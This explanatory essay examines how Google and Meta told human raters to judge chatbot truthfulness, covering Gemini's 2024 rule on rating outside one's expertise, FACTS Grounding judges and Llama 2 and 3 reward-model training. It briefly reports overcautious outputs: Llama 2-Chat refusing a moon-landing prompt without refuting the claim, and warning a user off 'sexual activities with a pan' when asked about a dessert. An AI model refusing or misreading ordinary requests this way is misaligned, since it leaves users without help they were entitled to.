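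Google also worked on Bard's accuracy by having contractors at Scale AI rewrite its answers and by giving users a button to double-check them. In Platformer's *How Google taught AI to doubt itself*, Jack Krawczyk, a senior director of product at Google, describes using the button on Bard's advice for getting rid of the smell of cooked swordfish. Bard had suggested cleaning the kitchen thoroughly, and the double-check showed that this would not work. Google did not run the check on every answer before showing it because, Krawczyk said, many uses of Bard don't need it.

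Two weeks after Alba's story, the head of Google UK, Debbie Weinstein, told the BBC that Bard was "not really the place that you go to search for specific information". She advised users to check Bard's answers with Google Search. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Bard's homepage warned that the chatbot would sometimes be wrong but did not include this advice.

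## Google Gemini, 2024: rating answers outside one's expertise

Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini in February 2024. By then, workers at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, were also rating it. Their guidelines told them to skip questions they lacked the expertise to judge, until Google reversed the rule in December 2024. TechCrunch first reported the change after seeing the internal guidance.

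Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that GlobalLogic had moderated Google's search results for years with a team of "generalist raters". In 2023 GlobalLogic added "super raters" for Google's AI products. One of the first 25 was Ricardo Levario, who had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that Levario graded and rewrote AI responses and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. In January 2025 GlobalLogic had about 1,800 raters. Generalists started at $16 an hour, while super raters, who usually had a master's degree or a doctorate, got $20 or more for the same kind of work.

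### The old rule and the new one

The old guidelines, as Engadget quotes them, asked raters who did "not have critical expertise (e.g. coding, math) to rate this prompt" to "skip this task". Coding and maths were only examples, so the rule could also cover medicine or law.

The new guidelines told raters that they "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." They were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the field. According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*, GlobalLogic announced the change as coming from Google. That makes Google's responsibility clearer than it was for the Bard guidelines.

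Raters could still skip a task only if it was "completely missing information", such as the full prompt or response, or if it had harmful content that required a special consent form. Neither exception covered raters who couldn't tell whether an answer was true. DeepMind's published rules for Sparrow had the same gap.

### A cardiology question under both rules

Techzine gives a niche cardiology question as an example of a prompt that raters could once skip. Suppose a former English teacher has to rate Gemini's answer to a user who asks whether a patient with a mechanical heart valve can switch from warfarin, an older blood thinner, to dabigatran, a newer one. Gemini's answer is yes, with five clear steps for switching. This is dangerously wrong, because patients with mechanical valves have more clots and more bleeding on dabigatran than on warfarin.

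Under the old rule, the teacher skips the task. If GlobalLogic then gives it to a pharmacist, Google receives a well-founded low score for truthfulness. If GlobalLogic drops the task, Google receives no rating, so nobody notices Gemini's mistake, but nobody rewards it either.

Under the new rule, the teacher has to rate the answer. They can see that it addresses the question, puts the steps in a sensible order and uses correct grammar, but they don't know whether the switch is safe. How they handle truthfulness depends on what the rule means by "parts". If it means qualities like formatting and accuracy, the teacher can rate the formatting and leave accuracy unrated. If it means passages of text, the teacher might confirm the statement that warfarin requires regular blood tests and skip the advice that could kill the patient.

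When a rater scores an answer outside their expertise, Google receives reliable ratings for style, a note that the rater lacks knowledge of the subject, and either no truthfulness score or one based on partial knowledge. If the form doesn't allow blanks, Google could also receive a truthfulness score that is confident but wrong.

A quick search would help with this question, because dabigatran's prescribing information rules it out for patients with mechanical valves. A search would help much less if the patient also had failing kidneys and the user wanted a dose. The quoted rules don't cover searching. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, one contractor on GlobalLogic's Google projects described doing "fact-checking all day" with five minutes per task.

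### Where skipped tasks went

One contractor objected in internal correspondence that the point of skipping "was to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". That is a good argument if skipped tasks did go to someone better, but the old rule, as quoted, instructed raters to skip and did not specify what happened to the tasks afterward.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity say the old practice was to pass specialised content to someone with more knowledge. But a worker with a PhD, whose employer they don't name, told them that the company had recruited experts in specific areas of biology and then given them the same work as everyone else, except for one task. Levario's background also shows that the title "super rater" doesn't imply medical training.

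Without a system for matching tasks to people, skipping is an inefficient way to find an expert. If one rater in 50 could judge the question about dabigatran, and GlobalLogic offered the task to raters at random, it would take an average of 50 offers to reach someone qualified. A vendor that knew which of its raters were pharmacists would need only one offer.

When raters skip tasks outside their expertise, uninformed judgements stay out of the data, even if no expert ever sees those tasks. But the data then contain few ratings on difficult subjects, so a developer learns little about how its chatbot handles them. A non-expert's rating of the layout of a medical answer has some use, and this is probably the best argument for the new rule.

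Raters may also have skipped tasks because they had too little time. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers at 28 vendors, and more than 60% said they at least occasionally skipped or escalated tasks because the target time was too short. The survey went out through social media and worker networks, so it may overrepresent people with complaints. But if GlobalLogic's raters behaved similarly, Google could not assume that every skip reflected a lack of expertise. It could have asked raters to give a reason for each skip instead of making them rate answers outside their expertise.

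The new rule also made raters more dependent on training and help from colleagues, but workers describe little of either. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that training was almost non-existent. Raters still had to reach 97% accuracy, using documents that did not cover the range of answers they saw. In early 2025, after union members circulated a survey on working conditions, GlobalLogic banned the use of its social channels during working hours. Fraizer reports that the company later forbade workers from asking one another too many questions. Raters who could not skip a medical question therefore had less chance to ask a colleague who might know the answer.

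It isn't clear how GlobalLogic measured the 97%. If it compared each rating with a reviewer's, a rater who admitted not knowing the field could still lose marks for a wrong rating.

### What Google's reply depends on

Google gave much the same statement to TechCrunch and Engadget. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes a version in which spokesperson Shira McNamara said that raters "do not solely review answers for content" but also give feedback on style, format and other factors. Google also told Engadget that the new wording need not change Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to rate only what they understood. It added that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms", though in aggregate they help measure how well its systems work.

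The point about style is true but limited, because "not solely" means that raters do review content, and Techzine lists truthfulness among the factors they assessed. A GlobalLogic worker on Google projects also told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they evaluated a model for factual accuracy as well as tone, grammar, punctuation and relevance.

Google's second point is better, but it depends on how the teacher's rating is used. The rating form would need a separate score for each quality and an option to leave truthfulness blank. If raters also give an overall score or choose between two answers, the teacher's view of the formatting will affect the result, and the wrong answer may win. Raters would also have to recognise the limits of their knowledge, which is hard when a false answer is easy to read and sounds reasonable.

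The note would then have to reach Google along with the rating, and Google would have to act on it, for example by discarding the truthfulness score, giving it less weight or sending the answer to a specialist. The standard loss for training a reward model doesn't use notes left in a comment field, so the teacher's preference would count as much as a cardiologist's.

It is not publicly known what the form looked like, whether the notes reached Google's engineers or what the engineers did with them. Google's reply succeeds if the company separated the flagged judgements of truth from the rest, and otherwise largely fails.

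The claim about direct impact is harder to reconcile with other evidence. Google has confirmed that human preference data went into Gemini 2.5, and Levario's work included rewriting answers. An undated job advertisement, *AI Evaluators for Gemini (US only)*, offers $20 an hour for tasks "used to train and evaluate" the model. The ad doesn't show that the tasks under GlobalLogic's skip rule were training tasks, and Google may have used those only for measurement.

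But uninformed ratings can do harm even if Google only uses them for measurement. Suppose Google tests two versions of Gemini on 100 cardiology questions, and the first gives 90 correct answers in plain prose while the second gives 70 in beautiful prose. Raters who know no cardiology may well prefer the second. If Google sets aside their truthfulness scores, it learns that the second version has better style but not which version is more accurate. Even if Google handled the notes perfectly, it would need another source of information about accuracy. It pointed Engadget to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week.

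### What FACTS Grounding measures

FACTS Grounding tests whether a model can answer from a document without adding anything. It has 1,719 examples, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024). Each contains a document of up to about 20,000 words, a user's request and an instruction to rely only on the document. Typical requests are to find or summarise facts. Google published 860 examples and kept the rest private so that developers could not train models on them.

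Other language models, called judges, score the answers. They first disqualify answers that don't properly address the request. Otherwise a model could score well with answers like "Wind energy is good but has some challenges", which is too vague to contain an unsupported claim. The judges then check whether the document supports every claim that needs support, and a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer. Each judge gives the model a score equal to the percentage of its 1,719 answers that pass, and the final score is the average across judges.

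The original version of the leaderboard used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that they chose models from three companies because models tend to favour their own answers, in this case by about 3% on average. For the Gemini and GPT-4o judges, they selected a prompt with instructions to label each sentence and not to use knowledge of the world unless it is truly trivial.

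The current version, FACTS Grounding v2, dates from December 2025. It keeps the same examples but has new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and a slightly different prompt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested the new judges on 320 answers that people had already rated. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human verdict 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. Both did worse than a judge that passed every answer would have done, since people had rated about 79% of the answers as grounded.

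Such a judge would be useless, so the team chose its judges by a measure that gives equal weight to recognising grounded and ungrounded answers. The published precision and recall figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about 51% of the ungrounded answers and GPT-5 about 32%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the original prompt, passed about 85%. The new judges are clearly better, but they still miss many errors that people catch. Among the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score, 74.2%, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%.

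Even a perfect judge would not have caught the advice about dabigatran, because the user supplied no document. Like other groundedness checks, the benchmark would also pass an answer that copied an error from its document. It would fail an answer that used medical knowledge to correct the error, because the model must not bring in outside knowledge that conflicts with the document. Jacovi and colleagues state this explicitly, and also say that the benchmark does not cover general factual accuracy.

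FACTS Grounding also contains few questions of the kind the skip rule covered. Medical documents make up 29% of the examples, but the outside raters who wrote the requests were told to avoid anything that needed expert knowledge. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about whether Gemini gives sound specialist advice, and none about how Google treats ratings from people who can't judge that advice.

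In December 2025 Google added tests that cover claims made without a supplied document. FACTS Parametric has 2,104 trivia questions that the model has to answer from memory, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of the television series *The Rockford Files*. FACTS Search has 1,884 questions that require several searches. FACTS Multimodal covers questions about images.

Google had three outside raters independently verify each answer to the Parametric questions, using the whole web and not just the link they received. They had to mark an answer inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if they found no support for it, or if sources disagreed. This rule is stricter on disputed claims than the earlier one for LaMDA, which let evaluators answer "Not Sure." If the raters found no Wikipedia page that confirmed an answer, Google dropped the question.

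These rules show that Google still asks for careful checking when it builds a test. But the Parametric and Search questions have short, fixed answers, and Google had published neither test when it defended the skip rule in 2024. None of the four tests scores a long answer to a medical question when the user has supplied no document or image.

### Dismissals and an automatic rater

GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of workers in the first months of 2025, soon after the rule changed, and had about 1,400 raters by May. It fired Levario in February, hours after responding to a complaint Levario had filed with Hitachi. In September WIRED reported that more than 200 further raters on Gemini and other Google AI products had lost their jobs without warning (summarised in Goreja, 2025, *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off*). Andrew Lauzon, who had joined in 2024, received a termination email on 15 August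 and heard only that the project was going through a "ramp-down".

WIRED had also seen internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train an AI system to rate answers. Some workers feared they were training their own replacement. Others blamed the dismissals on their complaints about pay and conditions, and at least two filed retaliation complaints with the National Labor Relations Board. Google again said that working conditions were the employers' responsibility.

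The timing fits either explanation, or an ordinary cut in spending. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* (2025) notes that it was unclear whether the automatic rater was good enough to take over. GlobalLogic had also hired very quickly. According to Goreja, it eventually took on as many as 2,000 super raters, with direct hires earning $28 to $32 an hour and those brought in through subcontractors earning $18 to $22.

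If the documents mean what WIRED took them to mean, the skip rule could affect more than the answers people rated. An automatic rater, like a reward model, can apply people's judgements on subjects they didn't know to any number of new answers. The English teacher's high marks for the advice about dabigatran would help set the system's standard for a good cardiology answer. The note about the teacher's lack of knowledge could prevent this only if whoever prepared the training data used it to filter the ratings. The accounts of WIRED's report don't say which ratings were used to train the system or whether it assessed truthfulness at all.

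The judges in FACTS Grounding are a different kind of automatic rater. They are general-purpose models that work from a written prompt, and Google has published how often they disagree with people. It has not published those figures for the system in the GlobalLogic documents.

No further change to the skip rule had become public by early December 2026, so it may still apply to people who rate Gemini.

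## Meta's Llama 2: truthful writing, and comparisons for helpfulness and safety

In July 2023, the same month that Bloomberg published its story on Bard, Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that other developers could download and build on. The family included Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained to hold conversations. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) described the training in unusual detail, including much of what Meta asked of its contract raters.

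Meta told the raters who wrote example answers to make the answers truthful. But truth does not appear in the published criteria for approving those answers. It is also absent from the published definitions of helpfulness and safety, the two qualities raters judged when they compared answers. Meta collected about 51 comparisons for every written example.

Meta published only a summary of its guidelines, but that was more than most companies offered. In October 2023 Stanford CRFM scored Llama 2 at 29% for transparency about labour, while the average for ten leading developers was 17%. According to Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a commentary on the release, Meta showed no sign of publishing the comparisons or the reward model. Without them, outsiders can't check how often raters preferred a false answer to a true one.

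### Writing truthful answers

For supervised fine-tuning, raters wrote both the prompt and the answer. Meta asked for answers that were "informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless". If a prompt could lead to a problematic answer, raters had to put harmlessness ahead of informativeness and helpfulness, but Meta did not tell them to put it ahead of truthfulness. Read literally, this meant a rater could refuse to explain how to start a car without a key, but not by claiming that it was impossible.

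The summary doesn't explain how raters were to make sure that an answer was true. They may have had to look up every fact, or just relied on what they knew. Google's procedure for LaMDA was more explicit, requiring a search for any claim that wasn't common knowledge. Meta's raters did have the advantage that they could write prompts about subjects they knew.

In one published example, a rater wrote a poem to help someone remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, and correctly wrote that air contains more nitrogen than oxygen.

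Meta also collected 1,000 examples about time, with questions such as "How long ago did Barack Obama become president?" The true answer changes every year, so each example included the date of the question and the date of the event, before which the question would make no sense. This is the paper's clearest example of Meta designing data around what makes an answer true.

Meta stopped collecting written answers at 27,540. It had set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and found that using fewer, better ones improved its results. The team then compared human and model answers for 180 examples. The model's answers were often just as good, so Meta moved more of the raters' effort to comparisons. The paper does not mention whether anyone fact-checked the 180 pairs, which matters because a model that has learned to write like a careful person can produce an answer that looks equally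 good but contains a wrong date.

Touvron and colleagues also observed that data from different annotation platforms and vendors could lead to "markedly different downstream model performance". They concluded that a developer has to check the data even when it pays a vendor to produce them. Meta therefore couldn't treat vendors as interchangeable, and a single set of published guidelines would not fully describe the data. But the paper doesn't name the vendors or explain how their work differed, so it doesn't show that one vendor's raters were more truthful than another's.

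### What reviewers and entrance tests covered

A team that Meta called "highly skilled content managers" read the raters' work and decided what to use for training. An answer had to be consistent with the earlier dialogue, follow the instructions in the prompt, and have no grammatical, spelling or other writing errors. It also had to avoid four kinds of content: criminal activity, dangerous behaviour, abuse and explicit sexual material. Reviewers could fix small problems of language, structure or style. If an answer needed major changes, they rejected it and wrote feedback for the rater.

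Factual accuracy is not among these criteria. Suppose the poem had included the false claim that air contains more oxygen than nitrogen. A reviewer could still have approved it on all four criteria, because it would have listed the ten elements in good English without offending or endangering anyone. A good reviewer might well have noticed the mistake and sent the poem back, since the writing instructions required truthfulness, but the published criteria did not require reviewers to look for such mistakes.

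Before any of this, candidates had to pass four tests.

| Test | What candidates did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in 50 minutes | 90% on the first part, then an average score of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two written answers | Agreement with Meta on 80% of the answers, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
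| 3 | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| 4 | Answers to at least six prompts from a choice of 18 | An average score above 4 |

The third test was demanding, because candidates had to match the team's preferences on at least 27 of 31 questions, or 87%. The paper doesn't include the questions, so it's unclear whether the test rewarded candidates for spotting errors. It would have if, for example, the team had ranked a plain true answer above a polished false one. In the fourth test, Meta judged whether each answer was ready for production, which presumably ruled out obvious mistakes, but candidates could choose the prompts they knew most about.

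None of the four descriptions mentions finding a source or checking a claim against one. The tests selected people who wrote well and shared Meta's judgement, but such people may still be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar claim is true.

### More than a million comparisons

For the comparisons, a rater wrote a prompt and received two answers from different versions of the model. The rater picked one and said whether it was "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta collected 1,418,091 of these judgements in 14 weekly batches, with 5,561 in the first and 249,356 in the last. Interconnects estimated that they would have cost roughly $25 million at market rates, or about $18 each.

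Meta collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety so that it could give raters specific guidelines for each. Helpfulness meant how well answers "fulfill users' requests and provide requested information", and safety meant whether they complied with Meta's safety guidelines. Instructions for making a bomb, for example, might be helpful but would be unsafe.

Neither definition includes truth, although helpfulness arguably implies it. Someone who asks when the Eiffel Tower opened wants the real date, so an answer of 1899 doesn't help them. Many raters probably agreed and would have rejected the false answer if they had recognised it. But the definition of helpfulness leaves raters to infer this themselves, and it doesn't settle how much a wrong date should count against an otherwise better answer.

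The answers averaged 234 tokens, or roughly 175 English words, so a rater had to judge about 350 words in each comparison. The conversations averaged almost four turns. The paper gives no time limit.

Touvron and colleagues had a good reason to prefer comparisons. People vary in how well they write, and a model that imitates them learns from their worst work as well as their best. But people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written. This applies to clarity, tone and organisation, which a rater can judge from the text alone. It applies less to facts, because a rater who doesn't remember whether a date is 1889 or 1899 can't tell which answer is correct without looking it up.

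The paper describes no option to skip, so a rater in that position had to choose anyway. They could mark the choice "negligibly better/unsure", but so could a rater who knew that both answers were correct and equally good. Meta could not tell from the label which kind of rater had used it.

The label did reduce the weight of the choice. Meta adjusted the usual loss for training a reward model by subtracting a margin, m:

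loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

In one version that Meta tested, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better/unsure". A larger margin makes training push the two scores further apart. If the reward model currently gives both Eiffel Tower answers the same score, a pick marked "significantly better" shifts the scores with a strength of σ(3), or about 0.95, while an unsure pick shifts them with a strength of σ(0), or 0.5. A guess therefore affects the scores a little over half as much as a confident judgement.

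Random guesses do little harm because they cancel out over many comparisons, but guesses consistently biased by something else, such as length or a confident tone, do more. Meta's results suggest that most unsure picks were close to random. On comparisons held out for testing, the helpfulness reward model predicted the rater's choice 80.7% of the time when the rater had marked it "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time for "negligibly better/unsure", compared with 50% expected by chance.

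Raters picked "unsure" much more often as the project went on. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to better models, which gave raters two equally good answers to choose from. That probably explains most of the increase, but better models also make mistakes that are harder to spot, and raters who were unsure for that reason would have used the same label.

To help its reward models recognise falsehoods, Meta built them from versions of the chat model, so that they would have the same knowledge. Touvron and colleagues reasoned that a mismatch in knowledge could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations, which are plausible statements that the chatbot has made up. A reward model built this way can penalise a false date, but it will learn to do so only if raters' choices favour accurate answers.

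### Safety guidelines and unqualified advice

In safety work, raters wrote prompts meant to draw out a bad answer, using methods such as role play, misspelling and questions with a false premise. They then wrote a safe answer or, later in the project, chose the safest of the model's answers. A good answer first dealt with any immediate danger, then explained the risks to the user and, if possible, added further information.

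Meta grouped the risks into illicit and criminal activities, hateful and harmful activities, and "unqualified advice" on subjects such as medicine, finance and law. The last group is the most closely related to truthfulness, because wrong advice on these subjects can do serious damage, but it mainly concerns whether a chatbot should give the advice at all. When Meta tested the finished model, it found relatively more violations for unqualified advice than for the other two groups, though still few. One reason was that answers sometimes lacked a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional".

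If Llama 2-Chat had recommended the dangerous switch from warfarin to dabigatran, a rater who knew no cardiology could still have marked the answer down as unqualified medical advice. The category's strength is that it protects users without requiring expertise from raters. But the same rater could have marked down correct advice for the same reason, so the reward model would have learned to penalize advice on the subject without learning which drug is safe.

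Meta also had a category for false information, which appears in the paper only in an example. For some dangerous prompts, Meta had the model answer with extra instructions and then trained it to give similar answers without them. The instructions for prompts labelled "False Information / Disinformation" told the model to immediately refute any misinformation in the prompt and give evidence with sources. In the example, a user asks for a silly guide to convince someone that the moon landing was faked. The model refuses and recommends fact-checking and credible sources, but never mentions the moon landing. When given a more general instruction to avoid harmful content, the model did state that the landing was not faked.

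Both the category and the instructions deal with falsehoods that a user asks for or brings up. Meta's safety test treated ordinary factual mistakes by the model as a separate problem. Raters scored answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, and Meta counted a 1 or 2 as a violation. An answer with no safety violation but a major problem of another kind got a 3. A harmless wrong date would therefore have lowered the score by a point or two without counting as a violation.

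Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023) recommends a similar approach to other developers. It advises them to write a content policy first, since this determines what they require of annotators, who then rank answers "from best to worst according to policies". In the guide, a content policy defines what content is allowable and may limit illegal, violent or harmful material. A developer could follow this advice closely without asking annotators whether an answer was true.

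### Where a false answer could lose points

Meta trained one reward model on helpfulness and another on safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict. When it used reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot towards higher-scoring answers, it combined the two scores with the following rule:

- Use the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as one that might lead to an unsafe answer, or if the safety score is below 0.15.
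- Otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

In Meta's tests, 89% of the answers that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored below it. Meta then rescaled the chosen score and subtracted a penalty if the chatbot had moved too far from its starting point, and neither step involved checking facts.

In an example with invented scores, the two earlier answers about the Eiffel Tower both get 0.97 for safety. The answer with the correct year, 1889, gets 0.70 for helpfulness, and the answer with 1899 and the pleasant paragraph about ironwork gets 0.80. Meta hasn't tagged the prompt, and both safety scores are well above 0.15, so only helpfulness counts. The false answer scores 0.10 higher, so training makes the chatbot more likely to write answers like it.

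The wrong year could lower only the helpfulness score. If raters had consistently rejected answers with wrong dates, the reward model might have learned to subtract more than 0.10 for the mistake, and the true answer would win. If raters had mostly missed such mistakes or thought them minor, the detail about the ironwork would decide which answer won.

The paper includes a real answer that was false but harmless. A user asks about the taste of "sex in a pan", which is a dessert. A version of the model trained without safety data described it as a popular Thai dish of fish, meat or seafood in a spicy, sour sauce. The reward models gave this answer 0.53 for safety and 0.18 for helpfulness. The low helpfulness score may be a penalty for getting the dish wrong, but the paper gives no score for a correct answer to compare it with.

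If Meta had tagged the prompt because of the word "sex", only the safety score would count. A later version of the model, trained with all the safety data, warned the user against sexual activities with a pan and scored 0.92 for safety. With the tag, this warning would score much higher than the answer about a Thai dish, although neither answer is about what the user meant.

Meta gave safety a score of its own and could have done the same for truth. In the safety comparisons, raters also recorded whether each answer was safe. Meta dropped every comparison in which the rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. It also used the labels to add a term to the safety model's loss, which raised the share of unsafe answers that the model detected from 73.0% to 90.4%. The paper describes no such label for truth and no step to remove comparisons in which a rater preferred a false answer to a true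 one.

One practical argument for the difference is that raters can usually see that an answer is abusive or explains how to build a bomb, but they often need a source to see that it's false. Truth labels based on quick impressions might have trained the reward model to favor answers that sound true, whether or not they are. Reliable labels would have required the amount of research that Google, too, had reserved for small evaluations. Still, Meta could have collected them for a fraction of its comparisons, and the safety results suggest that even partial labeling might have helped.

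### Honesty and TruthfulQA

Meta's instructions for the final evaluation of the finished model do mention honesty. For each of about 4,000 prompts, three raters compared responses from Llama 2-Chat and another chatbot and said which was better, meaning "helpful while also being safe and honest". The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%.

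Llama 2-Chat also beat ChatGPT on factual questions, but Touvron and colleagues warned that this didn't show how accurate it was or how often either model hallucinates. They had found cases in which both chatbots were right and raters preferred Llama 2-Chat for its style. Raters probably also judged some factual questions by style in the training comparisons, where the instructions, unlike those for this test, didn't name honesty.

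In this evaluation, Meta also used a system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the user's message, to tell the model not to share false information if it didn't know an answer. This instruction about truth was plainer than anything Meta published for the raters who compared the model's answers.

The best evidence on whether Llama 2-Chat became more truthful comes from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions on which people often hold false beliefs, in areas such as health, finance and law. Two language models trained to predict human verdicts judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. The table shows the percentage of answers that were both.

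| Model size (parameters) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33.29% | 57.04% |
| 13 billion | 41.86% | 62.18% |
| 34 billion | 43.45% | 67.20% |
| 70 billion | 50.18% | 64.14% |

The largest model's gain of 14 percentage points amounts to about 114 more questions. The share of informative answers also rose slightly, from 96.21% to 97.06%, so the gain didn't come from evasive answers. ChatGPT scored much higher, at 78.46%.

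The higher score can't be confidently credited to the instruction to write truthfully, because too much else changed between the two measurements. Meta began with public instruction data, then added the raters' written answers, and trained its reward models partly on other organisations' comparisons. Its safety training included examples in which the model was supposed to refute misinformation, which is useful practice for a test about misconceptions. Any of these could have raised the score. The raters' instructions were also presumably the same for both the 34-billion-parameter model and the largest one, so they don't explain why the smaller model gained 24 points and overtook the larger.

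Two rival models with 7 billion parameters, MPT and Falcon, scored only about one and two points higher after their developers fine-tuned them. Something in Meta's process evidently worked much better, but the rivals' methods differed in more than their rater guidelines. Meta reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the instruction. That would have required collecting two sets of written answers, one with the word "truthful" in the guidelines and one without, and training otherwise identical models on them.

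Later research suggests that models trained on general preferences could be more factual. *FLAME* (2024) found that the usual reward often gives higher scores to longer, more detailed answers, which tends to produce more false claims. This may be because a single overall preference score gives too little weight to factuality. The researchers changed both the supervised fine-tuning and the preference training to account for factuality. This raised the model's score on a test of factual accuracy in biographies by 5.6 points over standard training, without making it worse at following instructions.

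*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) describes an experiment that further trained Llama 2-Chat on pairs of answers ranked by estimated truthfulness. One version estimated truthfulness by comparing claims with reference texts, and another used the model's own confidence. Both made Llama 2-Chat more accurate on biographies and medical questions. The results show that the chatbot could still become more accurate when trained for truthfulness, but not that stricter guidelines for Meta's raters would have achieved the same.

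## Meta after Llama 2: the Llama 3 report and the 2025 content standards

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's next generation of models, the largest of which had 405 billion parameters. Raters compared pairs of answers, as they had for Llama 2, but Meta used their choices differently and added a separate method for reducing false answers. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that permitted the company's chatbots to give inaccurate information, including about cancer.

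### What raters did for Llama 3

For Llama 3, raters compared answers from two different models, picked one and marked it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". The Llama 3 report's description of this task doesn't define "better" or mention truth. The lowest grade for Llama 2 had been "negligibly better/unsure", but the Llama 3 scale had no label for raters who were unsure.

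Meta trained only on comparisons marked "significantly better" or "better" and discarded the others because the answers were too similar. It also removed the margin from the reward model's loss after finding that it helped less as the data grew, so a rater's grade determined whether a comparison was used but not how much weight it got.

This filter probably removed many guesses, since raters who can't tell which answer is right will often choose a low grade. But it may also have removed some choices in which raters caught an error. Suppose a rater notices that one answer wrongly dates the opening of the Eiffel Tower to 1899, but marks the correct answer only "slightly better" because the false one is more pleasant to read. With the margin version of Llama 2's loss, that choice would have pushed two equal scores apart with a strength of σ(1), or about 0.73. For Llama 3, Meta would have discarded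 it. If another rater missed the error and marked the false answer "better" for its paragraph about the ironwork, Meta would have kept that choice.

A new editing step gave raters a more direct way to correct mistakes. After picking an answer, they could rewrite it or tell the model how to improve it. Some prompts then had three ranked answers:

edited > chosen > rejected

If a rater picks the 1899 answer for its paragraph and then corrects the year, the edited and chosen answers differ only in the date. Length and tone can't explain the preference for the edited answer, so it gives the reward model an unusually clear signal about truthfulness. But the rater's original choice still ranks the 1899 answer above the short, correct one, so the same task also includes a comparison that favours a false answer. The edit also helps only if the rater notices the error. Meta asked raters to improve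 the answer, but the paper does not mention an instruction to check its facts.

The answers were also about a fifth longer than those for Llama 2, averaging 284 tokens compared with 234, so raters had more text to judge. Meta reviewed the comparisons and gave raters feedback, but the paper doesn't explain what reviewers looked for.

Raters also compared the finished model with its competitors on about 7,000 prompts, using a seven-point scale. The Llama 2 instructions for this kind of test had mentioned honesty, but the Llama 3 paper describes only asking raters which answer they preferred. Meta found that tone, structure and length heavily influenced the results, and acknowledged that it was hard to define objective criteria for a good answer.

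### Fewer human-written answers

The clearest published instruction about truth for Llama 2 applied to the people who wrote example answers. For Llama 3, most of the training data came from models, with only small amounts of "human-curated data". Meta typically had the chatbot produce 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, used the reward model to select the best one, and trained the chatbot to imitate it. An instruction to write truthfully would therefore have affected far fewer examples than raters' preferences did through the reward model.

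Meta included accuracy in an automatic quality check, in which a version of Llama 3 rated general English examples on a three-point scale for accuracy, instruction following, and tone or presentation. Meta counted an example as high quality and kept it if it received the maximum score or if its reward model score was in the top quarter.

The two tests often disagreed, and Meta found that combining them identified more of the good examples. But an answer could then fail on accuracy and still enter the training data because the reward model scored it highly. The paper doesn't mention giving the Llama judge a source to check against, so the judge's accuracy ratings may have relied on what the model had learned in training.

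Meta could check code more reliably than factual claims such as dates, because a crash reveals an error even if the model rated the program correct. For about a million synthetic coding dialogues, Meta checked the model's solutions for errors and ran them against tests that the model had also written. If a solution failed, Meta gave the model the error and had it try again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but corrected in this way.

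Meta relied more on people to teach Llama 3 to use tools such as a search engine. Raters chose between two messages from the model, or edited one if both had major problems. They could not rank or edit the search results, so if a result gave a wrong date, a rater could favour a message that cast doubt on it but could not correct the date in the result.

### Probing what the model knows

Meta's main method for reducing false answers did not use raters. Its principle was that this stage of training should teach a model to "know what it knows" and not try to add knowledge. The procedure had six steps:

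1. Meta took a passage from the pre-training data, the large body of text from which Llama 3 had first learned.
2. Llama 3 wrote a factual question about the passage.
3. Llama 3 answered the question several times.
4. Llama 3, now acting as a judge, used the passage to score whether each answer was correct.
5. It also scored how informative each answer was.
6. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to use as training data.

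If the passage says a small lighthouse opened in 1874 and the model gives a wrong year all ten times it is asked, Meta trains it to reply that it doesn't know. If the question is about the Eiffel Tower and the model answers 1889 all ten times, the training data reinforce answering. The fifth step matters because an answer like "I'm not sure" contains no false claim to replace.

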